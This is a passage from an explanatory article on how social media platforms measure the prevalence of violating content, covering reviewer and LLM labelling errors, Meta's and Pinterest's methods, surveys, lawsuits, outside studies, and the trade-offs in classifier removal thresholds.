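| Starting point | 0.05% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.145% |
| Reviewers make half as many wrong flags | 0.05% | 90% | 0.05% | 0.095% |
| Reviewers catch every violation | 0.05% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.150% |
| Users see half as many violations | 0.025% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.122% |

Halving reviewers' wrong flags reduces measured prevalence by about a third, though nothing on the platform has changed, whereas halving the violations users see reduces it by only about 16%. A company that trained its reviewers better could therefore report more progress than one that removed half its violations.

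Meta put hate speech at 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook in the last quarter of 2021. If reviewers had wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless views, those errors alone would have produced a higher figure. Unless Meta corrected for such errors, its reviewers can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.03% of harmless views as hate speech. Even a much lower error rate would matter. If true prevalence were 0.02%, and reviewers caught 90% of violating views but wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless ones, measured prevalence would be 0.028%, and more than a third of that would be wrong flags.

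Meta's main safeguard against reviewer mistakes is a second review. Meta says that two people may review a sample and that a third decides if they disagree. According to the 2022 management report, at least two people reviewed every sample. If reviewers made mistakes independently, this would almost solve the problem. In the starting case above, the tiebreaker would reduce wrong flags from 0.1% to about 0.0003% and raise the share of violations caught from 90% to 97%, so the measured prevalence would be 0.049%. But reviewers' mistakes aren't independent, because they follow the same guidelines and an ironic post that misleads one of them will often mislead the others. The tiebreaker is therefore much better at correcting careless mistakes than mistakes caused by confusion about the rules.

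Missed violations can be a larger problem than wrong flags. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta attributed a rise in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training, which had made the labels more accurate. More accurate labels raised the figure, so reviewers had probably been missing more violating views than they were wrongly flagging. Meta later cited changes to reviewer training to explain a rise in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram too.

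### Correcting for the errors

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

For the starting case this is (0.145% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), which gives back 0.05%.

The correction is unreliable when violations are rare, because it subtracts one small number from another and f is itself an estimate. Suppose experts check the reviewers' labels on 10,000 harmless views. They should find about 10 wrong flags, but could find 4 or 16 by chance. The formula gives a prevalence of about 0.12% with 4 wrong flags and a negative number with 16. To estimate f to within 0.01 points, the experts would need to check about 384,000 harmless views, nearly four times the size of the sample they were trying to correct.

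A more practical remedy is to have experts recheck only the views that the reviewers flagged, which in the starting case is 145 out of 100,000. If the experts were always right, they would reject the 100 false flags and keep the 45 real ones, for an estimate of 0.045%. This is slightly below the true 0.05%, because the experts don't see the five violations that the reviewers missed, but it is much closer than the original 0.145%.

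### Language models as labellers at Pinterest

Large samples with several reviewers per item are slow and expensive. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, used to run its large prevalence studies only about every six months. Each item needed at least two reviewers, and someone had to settle disagreements, according to Farooq, Manickavasagam and Dobi (2025), in *How Pinterest Built a Real‑Time Radar for Violative Content using AI*. Pinterest now has a large language model do most of the labelling and estimates prevalence every day.

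*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates prevalence. For each policy area, software draws a daily sample of 10,000 to 100,000 items in the paper's three examples. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's enforcement models. If two images have 1,000 views each and scores of 0.9 and 0.01, the riskier one is about 90 times as likely to enter the sample. Inverse-probability weighting then gives it about a ninetieth of the other's weight per view, so the scores affect how efficiently the system finds violations but not the average estimate. Items without a score get the day's median score, which keeps new content in the sample.

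The language model receives the image or video frames, any accompanying text, and a prompt reviewed by policy experts. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Its labels do not trigger content removal.

Sampling by risk score as well as views seems to work well. Compared with sampling by views alone, it increased the share of violating items in Pinterest's real samples by between 6 and 11.4 times. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the risk score narrowed the 95% range by about 46%. When Dobi and colleagues relied more heavily on the scores by raising them to the fourth power, the range became 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. This was because the system rarely picked low-scoring items, and a violation among the few it did pick would have counted for a very large number of views. When they made the simulated scores less accurate, the estimates stayed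 within 0.3% of the truth, but the range widened by up to 63%.

The labels are harder to assess. On test sets labelled by experts, the language model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of that of Pinterest's human reviewers, and its labels cost about 95% less. But a small difference in accuracy can greatly change the prevalence estimate. Dobi and colleagues point out that if the true prevalence is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of its flags are wrong. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid wrong flags. Replacing the model is also risky, because the share of violations caught differed by double digits between models.

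Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected estimate on its internal dashboards. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the model's false-positive rate, f, reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to rare violations. At a measured prevalence of 0.05%, the limit for f would be 0.005%. To show that the model stays below that limit, experts would have to check about 60,000 harmless items without finding any that the model wrongly flagged. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, so it can accumulate these checks over time, provided the model and the content stay much the same.

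Sudden increases in estimated prevalence get extra scrutiny because labelling errors tend to push the estimate up when violations are rare. The system relabels the same items, and experts examine the ones that affected the result most. They usually find that wrongly flagged items were close to the policy line. Dobi and colleagues also report that day-to-day movements in many policy areas come less from sampling than from labelling decisions and changes in what people post. Labelling more items would not reduce the movement from those two sources.

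Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so the evidence that its labels are accurate comes only from the company. The sampling method is easier to check because the paper gives its simulation settings.

Pinterest also uses imperfect classifiers in experiments that test whether a product change affects rare violations. Hand-labelling enough items for each version would be impractical, so analysts use a labelled random sample to estimate what share of views at each risk score are violating. If 60% of sampled views with a score of 0.8 are violating, 1,000 views with that score in the full logs count as 600 violating views. This gives much steadier estimates from the same labels, but analysts have to redo the conversion when the content changes. Otherwise, a new kind of violation that the classifier scores at 0.01 would add almost nothing to the estimate.

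### Meta's plans for AI in measurement

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the overview of the next enforcement report, for the first half of 2026, Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement but doesn't say whether AI also labelled the prevalence samples.

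If Meta uses the same model to enforce its rules and to label the prevalence sample, it can undercount violations. For example, if the model doesn't recognise a new coded insult, posts containing it stay up and are also labelled harmless in the sample, so the measured prevalence leaves out the violations that enforcement missed. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from its enforcement models largely for this reason. Meta didn't say in its announcement whether its systems will be separate.

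A change of labeller can also make prevalence appear to rise or fall. The simplest check is to label one quarter's sample both ways and publish both results, as Meta did when it redefined the proactive rate in 2022.

### Violative view rates and fake accounts

YouTube and Snap each publish a single overall violative view rate, whereas Meta gives a separate prevalence for each policy. It would therefore be a mistake to compare Snap's rate of about 0.01% with Meta's figure for hate speech alone. In the last quarter of 2021, Meta published a range or a single estimate for five types of violating content on Facebook:

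| Type of content | Prevalence on Facebook |
|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11% to 0.12% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.03% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.03% to 0.04% |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.03% to 0.04% |
| Hate speech | 0.02% to 0.03% |

These add up to about a quarter of one percent, or less if some views counted under more than one policy. The total leaves out the types of violation for which Meta gave only an upper limit and those, such as spam, for which it gave no figure. Even a complete total would not be a fair basis for ranking the companies, because each applies its own rules, and less content counts as a violation under looser rules.

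Meta measures the prevalence of fake accounts as a share of active Facebook accounts. It takes a sample of active users, and reviewers label each account as fake or genuine. Fake accounts count even if nobody ever sees anything they do. In the last quarter of 2021, the estimate was 5% of monthly active users. That figure can't be compared directly with a prevalence of 0.05% for violating content, which is a share of views.

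The base has since changed. In its report under the European Union's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's *daily* active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. The 5% from 2021 and the 5% from 2025 therefore measure different things. A fake account opened once a month would nearly always have counted in the old figure but would not count in the new one on most days.

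### What the outside reviews tested

Facebook's 2019 advisory group had seven members, including specialists in criminology, law and politics. According to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), they received a fixed fee before they began, so the payment did not depend on their conclusions. Facebook asked them whether its published metrics accurately and meaningfully measured violations and its response to them. It gave them confidential details of its methods and let them question its engineers and data scientists.

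They found the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence to how the authorities measure crime. But they had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the figures. Facebook reported that they considered its checks on reviewers' accuracy well designed "if executed as described".

The group made 15 recommendations, several of which addressed the limits of prevalence. It asked Facebook to look for ways to relate the metric to real-world harm and to account for the severity of violations. Plumb replied that Facebook could not establish a meaningful link to harm in the enforcement report, though research elsewhere might, and that severity was hard to measure consistently across countries and types of violation. The group also wanted Facebook to release anonymised or aggregated data behind the metrics, which would have let outsiders check some of the calculations. Facebook said it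 was exploring the idea.

Its first recommendation was to publish accuracy rates. Plumb objected that a correct decision is hard to define because reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to prevalence, which Facebook was already publishing and which also requires somebody to decide whether each sampled post breaks the rules. Meta did not add precision to its reports until December 2025.

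EY's opinion of May 2022 was narrower, covering only Meta's internal controls at the end of 2021 and the calculation of the metrics for the last quarter of that year. In the management report that contains the opinion, EY expressly gave no assurance about Meta's policies, how Meta identified and labelled violating content, or the appendix describing Meta's methods, where Meta said that at least two people reviewed every sample. EY added that different but acceptable measurement techniques could produce materially different results.

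The controls dealt with data-processing errors. Meta calculated each metric at least twice, once in its normal systems and once with separate scripts, and investigated any difference of more than 0.1%. This is a good way to catch programming mistakes, but it can't catch labelling mistakes because both calculations use the same labels.

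## Why fewer violating views may not mean less harm

Even a perfect estimate of prevalence would measure only views. Meta links views to harm by openly assuming that the impact of violating content is proportional to the number of times people view it. If that holds, a platform that halves its violating views also halves the harm they cause. This assumption is a choice, since for fake accounts Meta counts the accounts rather than views.

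### The case for counting views

Views are a sensible starting point for measuring the harm that posts do. Suppose two posts on the invented platform break the same rule. The platform deletes one after a single view but never finds the other, which gets 100,000 views. The removal count rises by one and the proactive rate barely moves, but prevalence triples, from 0.05% to 0.15%. Of the measures that large platforms publish regularly, only prevalence and the violative view rates at YouTube and Snap would reflect the second post.

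It is also hard for a company to lower prevalence by neglecting moderation. Hiding the report button raises the proactive rate, but it also raises prevalence, because more violating posts stay up and collect views. Deleting millions of old posts that nobody was going to read doesn't lower prevalence either. Because prevalence is measured from a random sample, labellers can find kinds of violation that no classifier flagged and no user reported, provided they recognise them.

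If the rules and the labelling stay the same, a clear fall in prevalence is good evidence that violating content makes up less of what people see, but weaker evidence that the content does less harm.

### Threats, insults and repeated exposure

Prevalence counts every violating view within a category equally. Suppose the invented platform has a single harassment policy, covering everything from mild insults to death threats, and all its violating views fall under it. In the first quarter, 40,000 of the 50,000 violating views are of insults and 10,000 are of threats. In the second, views of insults fall to 30,000 and views of threats rise to 15,000. Prevalence falls by a tenth, from 0.05% to 0.045%, but if a view of a threat does more than twice the harm of a view of an insult, total harm rises.

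Facebook considered severity hard to measure consistently. A platform could avoid weighing it by publishing a separate figure for threats, but that figure would be harder to estimate. If threats made up 0.01% of views, reviewers would have to label about 960,000 views to get within a fifth of the true value, five times as many as they would need for harassment as a whole.

Views are an especially poor measure of the harm from abuse aimed at one person. A death threat under someone's photo might get three views, including one from the person threatened, while a crude joke that 3,000 strangers scroll past counts a thousand times as much.

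Prevalence is also an average over all users. Suppose the invented platform has 100,000 users who each view 1,000 posts. Its 50,000 violating views could reach them in very different ways:

| Who gets the violating views | People who see any | Share of users | Violating views per person who sees any |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many people as possible | 50,000 | 50% | 1 |
| People at random | About 39,000 | 39% | 1.3 on average |
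| A small group | 100 | 0.1% | 500 |

Prevalence is 0.05% in every row. A gory accident photo may do the most harm when its views are spread widely, since one look is enough to upset someone. Posts that encourage self-harm presumably do much more harm when the views are concentrated in the small group, because such posts make up half of everything those hundred people see. A recommendation system could create this concentration without anyone intending it, by showing users more of whatever they have lingered on. The hundred people could also be extremists who share propaganda with one another, in which case the people most at risk are not the viewers.

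Finally, prevalence can fall because total views have grown. If a platform adds recommended videos to its feed and total views double from 100 million to 200 million, prevalence halves from 0.05% to 0.025%, even if people still see 50,000 violating views. Prevalence is the right measure of how likely the next view is to be violating, but the total number of violating views matters more for counting victims. Meta points out that a small prevalence can still have a large impact because people view so much content. At 0.05%, every billion views include 500,000 violating ones.

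### What the figure leaves out

Meta's prevalence samples exclude private conversations, where a good deal of harassment takes place. Instagram's 2021 Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey asked users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that 68.6% of users who had received unwanted sexual advances had encountered them in direct messages. Respondents could name more than one part of the app, so some of them had received advances elsewhere too. Instagram could have reduced prevalence to zero without stopping any of the advances sent in direct messages.

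If harassers move from public comments to private messages, prevalence falls but their victims are no better off, because the metric excludes private messages. That exclusion is defensible, since having reviewers read a random sample of private conversations would be a serious intrusion.

Prevalence also depends on what the platform's rules prohibit. If 10,000 of the invented platform's 50,000 violating views are of a type of insult that it decides to allow, prevalence drops to 0.04%, even though users see the same content as before. Meta relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, which makes its figures from before and after the change harder to compare.

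Prevalence never included much of what people regard as hateful. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. It scored them with its own antisemitism classifier and a general toxicity classifier, and blamed Meta's new policies for a surge in abuse. JNS's *Report spike in Jew hatred towards Jewish lawmakers* recounts Meta's reply that the method was flawed and that the old rules would also have allowed all but one of the examples in the study. If Meta is right, the rule change can't explain why those comments were up, and comments the ADL considered abusive would not have counted towards prevalence before or after January.

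Some harms have no prevalence figure. In May 2026, Meta told the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation the way it does for bullying and harassment (Meta, 2026). Misinformation is harder to measure because someone has to find out whether a post's claims are true before labelling it, whereas a reviewer can compare an insult with a written rule.

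Meta instead gave the committee figures on fake accounts and coordinated networks, which it said can spread false claims. It acted on about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, 99.9% of them before any user reported them. In the first half of 2026 it broke up six networks with a total of about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 Facebook pages and 704 Instagram accounts. None of these figures measures how much misinformation people see. The number of fake accounts removed fell by half between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, from 1.4 billion to 687 million, but that drop does not show whether false claims became rarer or more common.

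### What users report in surveys

Surveys measure bad experiences more directly by asking people about them. Besides BEEF, Meta ran the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), whose May 2020 results appear in a lawsuit described in Business Insider's *Meta 'misled' the public through a campaign* (2023). In that survey, 17.6% of Facebook users and 19.3% of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. The shares for graphic violence were 16.6% and 12.2%, and more than 20% said they had witnessed bullying or harassment. A few months later, Facebook published its first estimate of hate speech prevalence, 0.10% to 0.11% of views.

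At first sight, one of these hate speech figures has to be badly wrong. But the survey result is a share of people and prevalence is a share of views. If a share p of all views are of hate speech, and those views fall on users at random, the chance that someone who views n posts will see hate speech at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.105%, the chance reaches 17.6% after about 184 posts. Regular social media users can scroll through that many quite quickly. Both figures could therefore be right, even if the survey respondents had judged every post exactly as Meta's reviewers would.

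Survey respondents apply their own idea of hate speech, and the TRIPS category included discrimination, which is broader than what Facebook's rules forbid. People also forget some things they saw and misremember when they saw others, and those who had a bad experience may be more likely to respond. But a survey can cover private messages and posts that upset people without breaking any rule. It is therefore a poor way to check whether a platform enforces its policies, but a much better way to estimate how many people have had bad experiences there.

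Meta's spokesperson told Business Insider that the surveys don't measure prevalence in the sense the lawsuit implied, and that the company used them to develop features such as reminders to be kind when contacting strangers. The point about prevalence is correct. The account of the surveys' purpose is harder to accept in full, because an internal Instagram memo had called the TRIPS survey "our north star, ground-truth measurement", a role the company had publicly given to prevalence.

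Outsiders can run surveys without a platform's cooperation. The Neely Social Media Index, from the University of Southern California, repeatedly surveys a panel of American adults about their negative experiences on different platforms. Because the questions are the same for every platform, the answers are easier to compare than prevalence figures based on each company's rules. The answers still depend on memory and on what each person considers negative, and a panel of adults can't represent teenagers, the focus of the lawsuits.

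### The states' case against Meta

The TRIPS figures became public in November 2023, when a complaint on behalf of 33 American states was unsealed. The states argued that Meta advertised low rates of violations in its enforcement reports and left out survey data showing that users encountered harmful content far more often. They claimed Meta used the reports to "create the net impression that harmful content is not 'prevalent' on its platforms".

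A correct prevalence figure can still mislead people who take it as the answer to a different question. Few readers of "10 or 11 views in every 10,000" would have guessed that about one Facebook user in six had reported seeing hate speech or discrimination. Meta replied that the states had relied on selective quotations and cherry-picked documents. The arithmetic above supports Meta insofar as both numbers can be correct despite the gap between them. It doesn't settle whether a company that had both should have published only the smaller one.

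Besides challenging the enforcement reports, the states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. One of the first witnesses was Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had worked on the BEEF survey. Meta settled in the second week, before chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026), so the jury never decided whether the enforcement reports were misleading.

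New Mexico had sued separately, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta liable under the state's Unfair Practices Act for enabling the sexual exploitation of children and making false statements about their safety online, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). The penalty was $375 million, which corresponds to 75,000 violations at the act's maximum of $5,000 each. Meta said it would appeal, as TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* noted.

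The New Mexico jury considered whether particular statements by Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and global head of safety Antigone Davis had misled users, Lee reported in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* for the Associated Press. It also considered a list of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including the prevalence of content about teenage suicide, the role of Meta's algorithms in promoting sensational content, and its trouble enforcing the ban on users under 13. The first of these comes close to the subject of the enforcement reports. But the verdict was not a ruling on Meta's statistics, because a jury could find Meta liable on such a list without concluding that any published prevalence figure was wrong.

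Under the August settlement, Meta will pay 47 states up to $17 billion over ten years. A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta denied the allegations. Most of the terms concern app design, such as a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. Two others could affect what Meta publishes. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes an injunction against false, misleading or deceptive statements about safety features, and an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" who may speak directly to the attorneys general. EY's 2022 audit of the enforcement reports checked how Meta calculated its figures. An auditor with wide access could also compare those figures with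 Meta's own survey results.

### Counting hateful posts on X

Researchers outside the companies can't usually see who viewed what, so they tend to count posts instead. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this kind on X, formerly Twitter. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and promised to "defeat the spam bots". Earlier studies had found that hate speech rose immediately afterwards. Hickey and colleagues examined whether the rise lasted, using data from the start of 2022 to June 2023, which covered Musk's whole time as chief executive. They analysed 4.7 million posts in English, according to Interaksyon's *Hate speech on X surged for at least 8 months*.

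To find hate speech, the researchers searched for posts containing words from a list and then scored them with Perspective, an automated service that rates how toxic a text is. They kept those that scored at least 0.7. Hate speech was about 50% higher after the purchase, with increases in racist, homophobic and transphobic posts. They found no reduction in inauthentic accounts, though Musk had promised one.

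A word list misses hatred expressed in polite language and can catch harmless uses of an offensive word. These errors may not matter much for a comparison over time. If the method finds half of all hateful posts both before and after the purchase, the 50% increase is still right. But the comparison can mislead if the language changes in between, or if one common word drives the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X* (2025), Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo said that an earlier study had found an even larger increase. The difference apparently came from a single popular insult that the earlier word list had included.

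Gayo Avello considered the study solid overall, but the other two experts were more cautious about what caused the increase. Amalia Álvarez Benjumea, of the Spanish National Research Council, pointed out that the study had no comparison group, so news events or a change in who was using X could also explain the increase. Walter Quattrociocchi, of Sapienza University in Rome, added that toxic behaviour online tends to follow similar patterns whatever the platform's policies.

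The study also counts posts rather than views, so it doesn't measure prevalence in Meta's sense. X could have shown hateful posts to fewer people even as the number of these posts rose. Likes on hateful posts also increased, which suggests that people were seeing them, although Álvarez Benjumea warned that X had changed the rules on who could view and like posts during the period. Researchers outside X can't easily settle the question now because the company ended academic access to its data in September 2023. Gayo Avello thinks a study like this one has become practically impossible.

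### Abuse of members of Congress on Facebook

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a study of Facebook comments addressed to 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. Language models classified nearly 8 million comments from the six months before and the six months after Meta cut back its automated enforcement in January 2025. In an open letter to Zuckerberg, the center first reported that the number of comments containing violent threats and hate had quadrupled and the number containing bullying and harassment had doubled.

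Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* also gives the total number of comments, which rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. With that total, one can work out how common the abuse was:

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
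| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate each became about 1.7 times as common per comment, a much smaller increase than the fourfold one in the headlines. Bullying grew exactly as fast as comments overall, so it did not become more common per comment. Because of the denominator problem described earlier, a platform that reported only shares would have shown no change in bullying, although these politicians received 24,000 more bullying comments. Harmless comments also more than doubled, but that does not make a member of Congress who gets four times as many death threats any safer.

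The larger number of comments also makes it harder to tell what effect weaker enforcement had. Meta began recommending political content more widely at around the same time, which probably explains much of the growth. This may also have shown politicians' posts to strangers who disliked them, whereas earlier commenters had mostly been followers. If so, even the increase per comment partly reflects a change in audience. The second period was also the start of a new presidency, and as with X, there was no comparison group.

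The researchers checked some of the models' labels by hand and estimated their accuracy at about 79%. If this means that 79% of the comments flagged as abusive really were, about 6,000 of the 7,600 threats were genuine. Errors of that size would not explain the increase as long as the models made them at a similar rate in both periods.

A Meta spokesperson questioned the study's conclusions in a statement to *WIRED* and said the company's own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. That doesn't contradict the study, because comments to a hundred politicians are a tiny part of what people view on Facebook, and abuse there could multiply without noticeably changing the global average. Some of the comments the researchers counted as hate may also be allowed under Meta's rules. The hate speech figure also excludes violent threats, which Meta reports under a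 separate policy. *WIRED* reported that Meta had received examples of the threats in advance and did not address them directly. Many of the offending comments reportedly disappeared shortly before the study came out.

### Reporting posts to see what happens

The ADL also tested Instagram's ordinary user reporting system in 2026. According to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026), the researchers reported 150 accounts and 103 posts that they considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, a little over 7% of the 253 items. In 20 cases, it replied that it didn't have the capacity to review the report.

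Some of the material was serious. The researchers found at least 23 accounts spreading propaganda for Islamic State and al-Qaeda, often under captions about unrelated subjects such as gardening or the plot of a film. The description on one video of an execution by Islamic State was about a clock tower in Mecca.

Unlike prevalence, a test like this measures how a platform responds to reports. It can't show how common such content is, because the researchers went looking for it. They also chose what to report, using the ADL's standards rather than Instagram's, so the 7% is not an estimate of how Instagram treats reports in general. The ADL also had an interest in a striking result. It produced the study with JLens, an affiliate that lobbies companies through their shareholders, ahead of Meta's annual shareholder meeting.

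Meta answered that it had removed over two-thirds of the flagged accounts and posts before the ADL published its report, and that some of the rest broke no rules. These removals show that Instagram doesn't tolerate most of the material, but they also largely confirm the ADL's complaint. If two-thirds of the items deserved removal and Instagram removed only 7% when a user reported them, the reporting system missed most of the violations. Those misses would not have lowered the proactive rate, because it doesn't count reports that Instagram wrongly rejects.

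### Proposals for fuller exposure data

Surveys, post counts and test reports provide some of the information that prevalence misses, but outsiders have to gather it without relying on the companies. In *Metrics & Transparency* (2021), the Integrity Institute, an association of people who have worked on safety problems inside social media companies, sets out what platforms could publish themselves. The Institute called prevalence inadequate by itself because the metric doesn't show how many people in a society are affected or why they came across the content.

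The Institute would keep prevalence and add three measures, including reach, the number of people who saw harmful content over 7, 30 and 90 days, and frequency, the number of users with zero, one to four, and five or more harmful exposures. On the hypothetical platform, these figures would distinguish 50,000 people with one violating view each from 100 people with 500 each. They would also be much easier to compare with surveys, which count people too.

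The third addition is the cause of each exposure. Platforms would publish the share of harmful views that came from an algorithmic feed, the share that came from accounts the user followed, and how many of those follows had begun with a recommendation. They would also report how often the content came from accounts with previous offences. If most harmful views came from recommendations, a company could address them without deleting more posts. The Institute also suggested optional figures, including the average number of views before moderation and basic statistics on viewers. For harassment and bullying, it suggested data on the targets, who are largely left out of view counts. YouTube has since moved some way in this direction by grouping its removed videos by how many views they had received.

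Reach would be harder to estimate than the Institute's list suggests. A random sample of views rarely includes the same person twice, so the company can't use it to count each person's exposures. It would have to sample people and label everything they saw. For 1,000 users of the invented platform, that means a million labels. Small labelling errors would also distort reach more than they distort prevalence. If reviewers wrongly flagged one harmless view in 1,000, about 63% of people who viewed 1,000 harmless posts would appear to have seen at least one violation.

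The Institute also wanted platforms to release, each week, the 10,000 most viewed public posts and a random sample of at least 10,000 views of public content, with the scores the company's models had given that content. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 views would contain about five violating views. Outsiders would need roughly 19 weeks of such samples to estimate prevalence to within a fifth of its value, so they could check a company's long-term average but not a sudden change. They could also apply their own definitions of hate or misinformation to the same views, count threats separately from insults, and continue to count content after a platform had dropped the rule against it. The samples would not cover private messages.

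## How a removal threshold trades wrongful takedowns against missed violations

The Integrity Institute proposed that platforms publish their models' scores, but this would leave out the thresholds, the scores at which software takes a post down. Lowering a threshold makes the software miss fewer violations but remove more harmless posts.

### From score to removal

Suppose software now makes all the removals on the invented platform, and takes down every post that scores at least 0.8. Suppose also that its scores are *calibrated*, so that about 70% of the posts scored 0.7 really do break the rules. The platform's million posts might then divide up like this:

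| Classifier score | Posts | Violating | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | 5,000 | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 8,000 | 1,200 | 6,800 |
| Below 0.1 | 979,000 | 1,600 | 977,400 |

At a threshold of 0.8 the platform gets the same results as in the first section. Lower thresholds change them as follows:

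| Threshold | Removed | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3,000 | 300 | 7,300 | 90% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 5,000 | 900 | 5,900 | 82% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 8,000 | 2,400 | 4,400 | 70% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 13,000 | 5,800 | 2,800 | 55% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 21,000 | 12,600 | 1,600 | 40% | 84% |

Raising the threshold can never increase recall, because the software removes no new posts. It usually increases precision, because the posts that now stay up are the ones the classifier scored as least likely to break the rules, out of those it used to remove. Precision can fall only if the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives a score above 0.95 to every post containing a certain slur, including jokes between friends. If half the posts above 0.95 are harmless, a platform that raises its threshold to 0.95 will have a precision of only 50%.

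Precision is an average over everything the platform removed, so it is a poor measure of accuracy among the most doubtful removals. At a threshold of 0.25, 55% of all removals are correct. But lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.25 adds 5,000 removals, and only 1,600 of those posts break the rules. The platform takes down about two harmless posts for each extra violation it catches.

### A new threshold or a better classifier

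On a graph with recall along the bottom and precision up the side, the five thresholds lie on a curve that slopes down to the right. Changing the threshold moves the platform along this curve. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek quotes a study for the European Parliament which found that, at a given level of technical performance, "we can improve recall only by reducing precision".

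A better classifier shifts the trade-off curve, so both kinds of error can fall. If a retrained model removes 4,300 posts, of which 4,100 break the rules, wrongful removals fall from 300 to 200 and missed violations from 7,300 to 5,900. The old classifier would have made 900 wrongful removals to reach the same recall of 41%.

A company that reports fewer wrongful removals may have improved its classifier or only raised its removal threshold, as Meta in effect did for many rules in January 2025. Raising the threshold alone also means missing more violations, while a better classifier can reduce wrongful removals without that effect. Outsiders would need figures for both errors to tell which happened, and platforms rarely publish an estimate of the violations they missed.

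### Why precision is low when violations are rare

Suppose the invented platform automatically removes every post flagged by a classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts. It would remove 9,000 of the 10,000 violating posts, but also 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 48% of the removed posts would have broken the rules.

If b is the share of posts that break the rules (the *base rate*), r the share of violations the classifier catches and f the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags, then

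precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The classifier's precision depends heavily on the base rate, even though r and f stay the same:

| Share of posts that break the rules | Correct flags per million posts | Wrong flags per million posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Researchers often test classifiers on collections in which about half the posts are violating. A model can have 99% precision there and 48% on a platform where one post in a hundred breaks the rules. To reach 90% precision on that platform while still catching 90% of violations, it must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless post in a thousand.

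The base rate also changes over time. During a riot or a war, violating posts may become several times as common, and a smaller share of the same classifier's removals are then wrongful. Platforms therefore have a legitimate reason to adjust their thresholds in a crisis, though how far depends on how much the base rate has risen.

### What a threshold implies about costs

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful removal and C_FN the cost of a missed violation, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If a post has a probability p of breaking the rules, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is harmless with probability 1 − p. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper option when

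p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which, solved for p, gives

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

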